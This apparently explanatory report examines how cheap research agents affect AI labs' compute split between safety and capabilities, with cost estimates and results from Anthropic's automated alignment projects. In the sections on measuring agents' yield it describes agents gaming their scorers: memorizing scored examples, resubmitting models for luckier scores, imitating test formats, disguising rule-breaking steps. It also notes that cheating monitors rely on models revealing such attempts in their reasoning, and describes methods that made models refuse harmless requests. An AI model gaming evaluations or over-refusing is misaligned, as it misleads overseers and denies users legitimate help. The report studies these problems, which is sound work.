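# How cheap research agents change the split between AI safety and capabilities spending

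## What AI labs spend compute on and what research agents do

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. They train and run those models on specialized chips. Compute means the use of these chips, measured in chip-hours or in money. It is Anthropic's largest operating expense. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the prospectus that Anthropic published ahead of its sale of shares, which reports $5.6 billion spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and at least $542 billion committed to future compute.

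During 2025 and 2026, AI labs began to hand parts of their research to research agents, which are AI models that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and read the results with little human help. An hour of an agent's work costs between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars, well below an experienced researcher's hourly pay. Agents can do research that makes models more capable and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. Labs had to divide their budgets between the two before agents existed. Agents lower the price of the labor, but whether that is a reason to divide the budget differently is less obvious than it looks.

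### Three uses of the same chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a lab should divide its compute among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research.

Serving customers is inference, which means running a model after its training has finished. When somebody asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter, chips in a data center produce the reply. OpenAI does this for around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry's chips, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip used as a unit of comparison. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference and half to research and development.

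Capabilities research aims to make models able to do more. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of practice problems would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher writes a test that would show the improvement, builds the code to try the new mix on larger and larger models, and looks for bugs. If the gain persists, the lab uses the new mix in training its next main model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how agents have changed the company's research, describes much of AI research as this kind of effort to get an improvement into a core model, and says a failure at any step can delay the whole process.

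AI labs spend most of their research and development compute on trying things out. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs, which produced the released models, took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. The error bars are wide and the comparison covers only three companies, but the pattern held across firms of very different sizes. This matters because trying things out is the part of research that agents can take over.

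Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked on alignment failures including deception, which they define as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. They measured how often a small open model from Google did this on several public tests, and looked for ways of training it that would lower the rate without making the model worse at other things.

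Safety research is by far the smallest of the three uses. Gan starts by assuming that a lab at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated safety's share at about 6 percent of research and development compute for one week of that month. That total leaves out compute for customers, so the two safety shares are not directly comparable.

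A lab can often use a chip to train a model one week and for something else the next. In its prospectus, which Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and adds that demand has historically exceeded the capacity available. In August 2026, OpenAI put security restrictions on work with Astra, its strongest model at the time. Within a week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, and the chips allotted to other models rose by enough to offset about 85 percent of that drop. So when a rule pushes compute out of one project, the compute tends to move to another. In this episode, though, the chips moved only within research. It is less certain that chips set up for training could serve customers just as well, and Gan notes that Anthropic warns in the same prospectus that it may end up with infrastructure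 poorly suited to its needs.

### How a research agent works

Chen and colleagues describe their agents' routine in enough detail to follow it step by step. Four "librarian" agents first searched the literature and compiled a survey of known methods. Five research agents, each running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on the same failure. Each of them went round this loop:

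1. **Read.** The agent reads the survey, a briefing that names the tests and the rules, and a leaderboard of everything the five agents have tried. It also searches the web.
2. **Propose.** It ranks a few candidate methods and writes up the best one as a short paper, with the training objective, the data and the settings. The system freezes this paper before any result comes in, so that the agent cannot adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.
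3. **Code.** It writes the program that will do the training. A separate model, acting as a monitor, reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies behavior from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
4. **Train.** The program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a newer relative of the H100.
5. **Score.** A separate evaluator runs the trained model through three to five safety tests. The score combines them in such a way that a method with no gain on one test gets zero overall. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities.
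6. **Repeat.** The result and the code go up on a shared forum. The agent begins again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried, until 48 hours have passed or the scores stop improving.

Other teams give their agents less structure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let their agents decide when to form a hypothesis, analyze data or train a model, because human-prescribed workflows had often made results worse in early trials. The agents still shared findings and code and sent their answers to an outside scorer.

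Both projects chose problems whose results a program can score, which Wen and colleagues call outcome-gradable. An agent can make hundreds of attempts at such a problem without anyone looking at each one. Much research has no such score, and agents inside a company mostly do more piecemeal work. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents into six phases of work (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). In January 2026 the agents mainly wrote code. By August their use had grown in every phase, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

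An agent uses chips in two ways. Running the agent is inference, in which the model reads, reasons and writes code, using a little chip time for each word. The study it carries out also needs experiment compute, which is the chip time for training and testing other models. Chen and colleagues' estimate of roughly $4 an hour for their agents covers only inference, while the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues report covers both.

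The ratio of experiment compute to agent work depends on the study. In the deception project, the agents proposed 163 methods, which at half an hour each comes to about 80 chip-hours of training, not counting scoring. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would put in 240 agent-hours, so each hour of agent work used about a third of a chip-hour of training. That figure is so low because the target model was tiny. The final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is at the other extreme. Epoch AI estimates that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and the low ends of those ranges give about 86 million chip-hours. The experiments that lead up to such a run are smaller, but an idea that has to be tested on a large model still needs a great many chips, however little the agent that proposed it costs. OpenAI says that compute already limits progress in its own research and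 may limit it more as other bottlenecks ease.

### What would justify a different split

Agents make research labor cheaper for both safety and capabilities work. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Cheaper labor alone is therefore not a reason to shift spending toward either one.

The reasoning is ordinary economics. Take a lab that had divided its research budget sensibly before agents came along, so that the last dollar spent on safety did as much good as the last dollar spent on capabilities. What the last dollar is worth depends on two quantities multiplied together: how much research it buys, and how much that additional research matters. If agents raise the first quantity by the same factor on both sides, and the second does not move, the two last dollars are still worth the same and the lab has no reason to shift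 money. (A lab whose division was wrong to begin with should correct it, but that was true without agents.)

So the split should change only if safety and capabilities differ in how much they gain from agents, how much more research they need, or who pays for it.

Research agents could help safety and capabilities research by different amounts because labor is scarcer in one than in the other. Wen and colleagues say that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If capabilities research is limited mainly by chips, cheap labor should help safety more. However, the claim about alignment is a judgment by people who work in the field. Safety research may also have fewer problems that a program can score, which would reduce its advantage.

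Faster capabilities research could increase the need for safety research because it brings more capable models sooner. In Gan's model, danger rises with capability and safety knowledge scales down all later danger, so earlier results protect against more of it. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If that is right, an extra safety result is worth more than it used to be, even if agents help safety and capabilities research equally.

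The tradeoff in adding safety compute can depend on where the lab takes it from. If it comes from serving customers, they get less service now, but new models still arrive on schedule. Taking it from capabilities research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but also postpones whatever good those models would do.

A lab concerned about safety would hope that agents bring differential acceleration, which means speeding up safety research more than capabilities research. For example, agents might triple the pace of safety work while doubling the pace of capabilities work. If they doubled both, each new level of capability would arrive with the same safety research behind it as before, but in half the time, so anything agents do not speed up, such as passing laws, would have half as long to catch up. The idea comes from differential technological development, a term the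 philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2002 for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Gan describes moving compute between safety and capabilities as a quantitative form of the same idea. A lab can also raise the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress by pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities.

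### A disputed line

It is often hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, though all of this assumes that one can. For example, a model asked for a three-sentence summary without names might return five sentences full of names. Training it to follow such instructions makes it behave as people intend, which is the aim of alignment research, and OpenAI presented InstructGPT, the model it trained this way in 2022, as alignment work. But the same training also makes a model far more useful, and so more valuable to sell. It also makes the model better at carrying out harmful instructions, unless other training prevents that.

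Chen and colleagues, who study alignment, treat instruction-following as a capability. To check that a new method has not damaged a model's general abilities, they test the model on broad knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following (IFEval). But their list of alignment failures includes hallucination, which they define as making claims that a provided source does not support. Customers who pay for reliable summaries would probably see a fix for hallucination as a product improvement.

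How a lab classifies its work can greatly change its reported safety share. Suppose a lab spends 6 percent of its research compute on work that everyone would call safety and another 10 percent on training models to follow instructions. Its safety share is 16 percent if instruction training counts as safety and 6 percent if it doesn't. An outside inspector could not easily decide which figure is right. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a workload is training or inference, but that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder, and that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities.

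One workable approach is to sort research by its purpose and measure its spillover separately. Spillover is how much safety research also makes models more capable, or how much capabilities research also makes them safer. Instruction training done for alignment would then count as safety research with a large spillover, and a lab that funded more of it would have to subtract the capability gain before claiming that safety had advanced relative to capabilities.

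## Working out what an hour of agent research costs

Anthropic has published two prices for an hour of agent research. Wen and colleagues put it at about $22 in April 2026, and Chen and colleagues put it at roughly $4 that August. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the price fell by four fifths in four months. Someone setting a budget also needs the cost of a whole study, including chips, scoring, failures and people's time, which neither project gives.

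### Why $22 and $4 are not a trend

The $22 figure is a bill of about $18,000 divided by the 800 hours that nine agents worked in total. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the project, says the bill covered tokens and model training. (A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge for inference by the token.) The $4 figure covers inference alone, at the price an outside developer would pay.

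Adding the cost of chip rental makes the August figure roughly comparable. In the deception project, each agent-hour used about a third of an hour of training on an H200 chip. The median price for renting an H200 in August 2026 was $4.47 an hour, according to Akash Network, which sells chip rental. That adds about $1.50 per agent-hour, for a total near $5.50.

Even the difference between $22 and $5.50 is weak evidence of how prices changed, because the experiments differed. In April a single training run could take almost two hours, and one of the best methods trained 16 versions of the model and combined them. In August each method got about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents also ran on different models, Claude Opus 4.6 in April and Opus 4.8 in August. If inference already cost $4 an hour in April, training would account for the other $18, or about four H200-hours per agent-hour at the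 August rental price. That is plausible for methods that train 16 models, so smaller experiments could explain the whole difference. Outsiders can't check this because the published total doesn't separate token costs from training costs.

Cost per agent-hour can mislead because it counts clock time, and an agent uses few tokens while it waits for a training run to finish. If the five agents on the deception project ran for the full 48 hours, each of their 163 methods took about an hour and a half, a third of which was training. A project with longer training runs would have a lower inference cost per agent-hour but a higher total cost. Cost per method tried is often more informative, and here it was about $6 of inference.

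A bill from outside the labs suggests that $4 an hour is a realistic price for inference, though not a guaranteed one. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer, Steinberger, who ran 100 coding agents for a month at about $13,000 each. If the agents ran nonstop, that is $18 an hour. The article puts an optimised version at about $3,000 per agent, or $4 an hour.

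### The bill for one project

The deception project used five agents for 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours. At $4 per agent-hour, inference comes to $960. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate 240 hours would cost $36,000.

The $960 covers only the research agents' inference. It excludes the inference used for the literature survey and for the monitors, which had to approve a program again whenever an agent edited it. It also excludes the inference for another monitor, which checked the full record of each agent's work for cheating after the runs.

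For experiment compute, the project's roughly 80 H200-hours of training cost about $360. Rental prices vary by provider, but the difference has little effect here. On October 10, 2026, IntuitionLabs found the older H100 listed at $3.99 an hour from two providers and $5.97 from Amazon, and even at $6 an hour the training would cost only $480. Whether the chips are used for other work between runs matters more. If each agent keeps an H200 to itself for the full 48 hours, the lab pays for 240 chip-hours, about $1,070, which is more than the inference costs.

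Scoring the trained models also takes chip time. The tests of general ability take minutes on one chip, and some of the safety tests use a second model as a judge. If scoring takes as much chip time as training, it adds another $360.

These totals include failed runs if they count every method tried. The cost of the winning method alone leaves them out. In a side experiment on jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to comply with harmful requests), Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,188 methods but trained and scored only 453. The other 735 used agent time without producing a score. A total can also omit whole runs. The $18,000 in April paid for one team of nine agents, but Wen and colleagues also ran a second team for comparison and many trial runs while building the system.

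Human supervision adds to the cost. Before admitting a test, Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. Doing the same for the three tests that the deception agents worked on, plus the one hidden from them, means inspecting about 200 items. At two minutes an item, this takes nearly seven hours and costs about $1,000 at $150 an hour. Somebody also has to read the best methods at the end, since Anthropic expects automated research to require human inspection of both results and methods. Eight hours is a modest estimate for the inspection and reading together.

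| Cost | Quantity | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for research agents | 240 agent-hours | $4 | $960 |
| Training | 80 H200-hours | $4.47 | $360 |
| Scoring (assumed equal to training) | 80 H200-hours | $4.47 | $360 |
| Human supervision (assumed) | 8 hours | $150 | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | | **$2,880** |

That works out at $12 per agent-hour, three times the quoted price, and people are the largest expense. The table still leaves out the monitors, the literature survey and the labor of building the system. That labor adds much less to the cost per problem if a lab reuses the system on a hundred problems than if it builds it for one.

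Larger target models would change the proportions completely, since one hour on a thousand H200s costs $4,470, more than this entire project. The proportions would also change if the agents needed more help, as OpenAI's often do on longer tasks. Fifteen minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour costs as much as nine hours of an agent's inference.

### An agent's hour and a researcher's hour

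The $960 and $36,000 figures both cover 240 hours, but an hour of agent time and an hour of human time don't produce equal amounts of research. Chen and colleagues collected 30 written proposals, covering seven alignment failures, from 28 researchers who had up to eight hours for each proposal. By coincidence, that also comes to at most 240 hours, or $36,000. Running five agents for 48 hours on each of the seven failures would cost $6,720 in inference and produce about a thousand methods, with working code and scores.

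However, the agents' hours do not convert neatly into the researchers' hours. Counting the agents' methods overstates how many different ideas they had. On sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to what the user believes, 98 percent of their methods took the same basic approach. The researchers, meanwhile, could not test and revise their proposals, which they would normally do.

A budget holder can estimate how good an agent has to be to justify its cost, even without a conversion rate. At $12 against $150, an agent-hour is better value than a researcher's hour if it does more than 8 percent as much on the same problem. That is a low bar for work that consists of trying many variations. Where agents cannot do the work at all, the price of their time is irrelevant.

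Low hourly prices can still add up to a large bill. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside developers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as that, and the heaviest users' agents nearly six times as much. (Dividing the $600 by OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would not give an hourly price. The $600 describes the median person, while the 3.1 comes from totals for the whole research organization.)

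### Why the bill can rise as prices fall

The price of a given level of model ability has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what each model cost to run through a whole test. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, it estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and nearly twelvefold a year on competition mathematics.

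The third test, SWE-bench Verified, uses real programming problems and is the closest of the three to what research agents do. Its central estimate is also a price fall of about fivefold, but this comes from only 13 data points, and the 90 percent confidence interval runs from a price increase of nearly 50 percent to a 32-fold fall. A lab that plans on its agents getting five or ten times cheaper every year is relying mostly on evidence from exam questions.

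Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price about threefold each year, and that the rest of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. One algorithmic improvement is to build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold.

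Older estimates of the fall were much larger. Epoch AI had found that prices dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability measured. But those were prices per token, and a newer model may use many more tokens to finish the same task. Sometimes it uses fewer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach that score in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell to about a third rather than a ninth.

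None of this lowers the bill of a lab that always uses its newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the bill goes up tenfold.

Labs can avoid some of that by giving routine work to a cheaper model. eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, a reading list for company founders, notes OpenAI's September 2026 statement that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Whether a near match is good enough depends on the research. If the weaker agent needs one more hour of a person's help, the cost of that hour can easily cancel the saving.

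Researchers also do more runs when runs get cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. An experiment that wasn't worth running at $500 may be worth running at $50, and a researcher who used to try three variations may now try thirty. Use at OpenAI has grown quickly. Willison (2026) read the company's chart as showing that the median researcher's daily use rose from around $150 in June and July to roughly $600 by late August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last, since a year of it would multiply spending by about 4,000. But just three months of it would multiply spending by eight, more than offsetting a fivefold price fall that takes a year.

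Willison guesses that spending jumped when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the main cause may be demand for a better agent rather than a rebound from lower prices. Either way, a lab that wants to hold its agent spending steady can't rely on falling prices and has to set a limit.

### What else the chips could do

A university group that rents chips and buys tokens pays the list price for agent research. When a lab runs its own model on chips it has already paid for, its real cost is the opportunity cost, meaning whatever it gives up by using those chips for agent research.

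A company that uses chips for research gives up, among other things, the revenue they could have earned from customers. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's projections, that the company used about $2.7 billion of inference compute to earn $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025. Each dollar of compute serving customers therefore brought in about $1.67. At that rate, the 160 chip-hours of training and scoring in the deception project, which would rent for about $720, could have brought in about $1,200. The gap has probably widened since, because Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its spending on all compute, including research. These figures are averages, however, and the last few chips assigned to customers may earn less. Some chips set up for research may not be suitable for serving customers at all.

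The correction works differently for the agents' own inference. The $4 is what a customer would pay for those tokens, so it is a fair measure of the lost revenue if the lab can serve everyone who wants to buy at that price. It is too low when customers want more than the lab can supply, because some of those turned away would have paid more and some may leave for a competitor. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve them 3.4-fold, and noted that Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours. The demand figure is rough, since it mixes tokens from large and small models. In November Epoch AI put the past year's growth in capacity for agent work higher, at 4.6-fold, which is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

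The rental market shows the same shortage. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reported that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for rent on demand had sold out. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that median prices for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although part of that rise may come from more powerful chips entering the listings. So the chips for an agent-hour have been getting more expensive, while a given level of ability has been getting cheaper. And once capacity has sold out, a lab can no longer tell from the posted price what one more chip would cost.

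A lab can also give up other research to run a safety agent. OpenAI kept about half of its 2025 compute for research and development even though it could have sold more of it to customers. A company that does this must expect the last chip-hour it spends on research to be worth at least the revenue it turns down. If a safety agent takes that chip-hour from a capabilities experiment, it costs the company whatever the experiment would have been worth, which can't be looked up in a price list.

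Chip scarcity varies with the time of day. Besides cutting peak quotas, Anthropic has offered customers incentives to use its models at quieter times. Research agents can run at night, and using an otherwise idle chip costs the lab little beyond electricity. Scheduling agents for quiet hours could therefore bring their real cost below the list price, at least for inference and short training runs. Training runs that last for weeks also need their chips during busy hours.

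## Measuring what agents achieve in safety research

The price of an agent-hour means little without its yield, the amount of safety progress it produces. Anthropic's two projects measured that yield in some detail, and both found large gains on small models. The value of those gains for commercial models is less clear.

A fair measurement needs a score, a human baseline, a hidden test and a transfer test, which researchers should settle before the agents start. The score turns an aim, such as less deception, into a number that a program can compute. The human baseline shows how hard the problem is for people working toward the same score. The hidden test, which the agents never see, shows whether a method does more than raise that score. The transfer test tries the finished method on a different task or a larger model, because the experiment uses a small model as a stand-in for larger ones.

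Without a hidden test, the other numbers can be badly wrong. Chen and colleagues let a team of agents work toward a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. It closed only 2 percent on a second test of the same failure and made the model worse on a third. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem outside safety, in work on recordings of Quran recitation. One of two leading agents raised its score by any available means, including memorizing the examples it was scored on. When the instructions disclosed that there was also a held-out test, that agent stopped memorizing and the apparent gap between the two agents disappeared.

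### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do and whose answers they can't reliably check. The April 2026 project studied a small version of this problem. Wen and colleagues used an open Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters in place of the human supervisor, and one with 4 billion parameters in place of the smarter AI.

EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on the same problem, describes the set-up in three steps. The small model learns a task and then labels new examples, mistakes included. The large model trains on those labels. Another copy of the large model trains on the correct labels, which shows the best it could have done. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

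PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the task is to pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred. A weak teacher model picks correctly 60 percent of the time, and a larger student model would reach 80 percent if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 65 percent after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 missing points, so its "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its teacher, and a negative PGR means it did worse. An error of one point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, and by more when the gap is smaller, so small gaps give noisy results.

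The main experiment used a task of this kind. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. In the invented example, the student would get 64.6 percent correct with the researchers' best method and 79.4 percent with the agents', almost as many as if it had never had a weak teacher. EleutherAI's work suggests that the problem isn't easy, since only one of the training changes it tried showed possible signs of helping consistently.

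The agents outperformed the researchers, but they had more time and freedom. The two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods, or about 112 hours in total at eight hours a day each. The agents worked for 800 hours, had the code for those methods, and were free to invent new ones. The result therefore doesn't establish how well two researchers would have done with the same freedom and several more weeks.

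The 0.97 result also doesn't come from a strictly hidden test. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could send predictions to the scorer as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods rather than for checking the final choice. Some agents exploited the scorer in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very low, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

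Better evidence comes from trying the finished methods on new tasks. The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks, where the model had to judge whether an answer was right. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied on the large model's guesses before training, which were poor for code.

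The transfer results deserve more weight than the 0.97 because the agents had not worked on the mathematics and coding datasets in the main experiment. The researchers had held these datasets back because agents kept finding shortcuts in them, such as noticing that the most common answer to a problem is usually right. Some shortcuts even passed tests built from harder or newer problems, so testing on fresh questions of the same kind is not enough, and a dataset from a different source and subject is safer.

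The researchers also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78, not the best one, which had reached 0.97. How the best method would perform on a production model is therefore unknown. The method they tested relied on the large model having clear preferences between two replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

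### Ten failures and a stricter score

The August 2026 project was closer to everyday alignment work because it studied ten failures that models already show, rather than one stand-in problem. The failures were deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, hallucination, prompt injection, power seeking, social bias, privacy violation, concealing uncertainty and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for a goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that performed badly enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. The gains might be smaller on a model with less to fix.

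The score works much like PGR. For each test, it is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. The three to five tests for each failure are then combined with a geometric mean, so an agent can't score well by doing well on the easy tests and neglecting a hard one. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 percent, but the geometric mean is 43 percent.

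Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. In the deception project they closed 82 percent, and they averaged 85 percent over several repeats.

Each failure also had a hidden test, which the operating system prevented the agents from accessing. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests, but some of these tests were more demanding than others. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from the same collection of text adventures, and the one for privacy used a different regulation from the same benchmark. For prompt injection, the model had to work with tools as an agent, which was a much bigger change from the tests the agents had optimized for.

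Chen and colleagues then ran a less predictable check with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model invents a situation meant to draw out the bad behavior and talks to the model under test for up to five turns. A judge model rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The winning method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1 on prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 on deception. The deception result is just over a quarter of the way to a perfect rating, whereas the same method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the original tests. The two scales aren't equivalent, since the audit counts only the worst moment, but a reader who saw only the 82 percent figure would probably expect a more honest model than the audit found.

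A higher leaderboard score did not always mean a better audit result. In the Petri audit, a deception method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well as the winner, within the margin of error, and one from the very bottom made the model more deceptive than it was without the training. On prompt injection, 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they leave open whether improvement levels off above the middle.

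The gains did carry over to larger models. For each failure, the researchers applied the chosen method to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original, and the trained model still beat the untrained version on the hidden test. But a model 4.5 times the size of a 2-billion-parameter one has only about 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the 671 billion of the DeepSeek model whose running costs were discussed earlier.

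### The comparison with 28 researchers

On all seven failures for which people submitted proposals, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human one. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours before getting ahead. The 28 researchers had an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the researchers' proposals as written and trained each one with three random seeds.

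Having no chance to revise severely handicapped the people under this scoring. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A proposal scores zero if even one test shows no gain, which can easily happen with an untried idea. A researcher who saw the zero might have fixed the problem in an afternoon, and the agents had about 150 chances to make such fixes. Chen and colleagues say that they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

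The headline figures for deception are also not directly comparable. Anthropic sets the agents' 85 percent beside 20 percent for people, but the human figure is the average of the proposals, while the agents' figure is the average of the best method from each of several runs. Anthropic also says in the same summary that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Depending on whether this means percent or percentage points, the best human proposal closed between 62 and 71 percent of the gap, which is impressive for an idea that nobody had tested.

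The comparison also favors the agents because their figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would overstate the true quality by about 8 points on average. The best score among four or five human proposals would overstate it by only about 3 points. Noise on that scale could explain part of the agents' lead on deception, but probably not all of it.

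The monitor that checked the agents' records flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In two thirds of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged methods, none of which was a winning method. The 2.4 percent is a minimum, since it covers only what the monitor recognized. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for later models.

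### What the fixes did to other abilities

The winning methods all passed the project's check on general abilities, but the check was loose. It used 200 to 300 questions for each of the three abilities, and a method failed only if a score dropped by at least roughly 11 to 13 points.

Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, and on five of them, including deception, it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was within the margin of error, which is why the methods passed, but all ten together are much harder to attribute to chance. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, each model's score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. The true probability is somewhat higher because several projects started from the same model and so shared a baseline. The methods most likely made these models somewhat safer and somewhat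 worse at doing what people ask. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a more cautiously worded version of the study, says that the methods "largely" preserve general abilities.

Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safer. Chen and colleagues saw this when they ran the agents on two bigger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, with eight H100 chips apiece, and tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior at once. This time they scored the results with Petri. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined scale where 100 would be perfect. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Every method that scored between those two failed the same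 check. A team that did not measure refusals would have reported more than twice the score and released a less helpful model.

### A trial on a production model

The trial most relevant to a lab used Claude Sonnet 5 as the research agent and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to fix. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, so this resembles a future in which a lab's current model helps to align its successor. The early version had received some initial training with alignment in mind, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72 percent of that gap.

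Coming that close with about 2,400 training examples is striking, and it partly eases the doubt left by April's 0.5-point gain. But Sonnet 5 spent its 60 hours optimizing for Petri, the audit that produced both figures, whereas the main study had used Petri as an independent check. Anthropic's production training also has to address many problems that the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, and they did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

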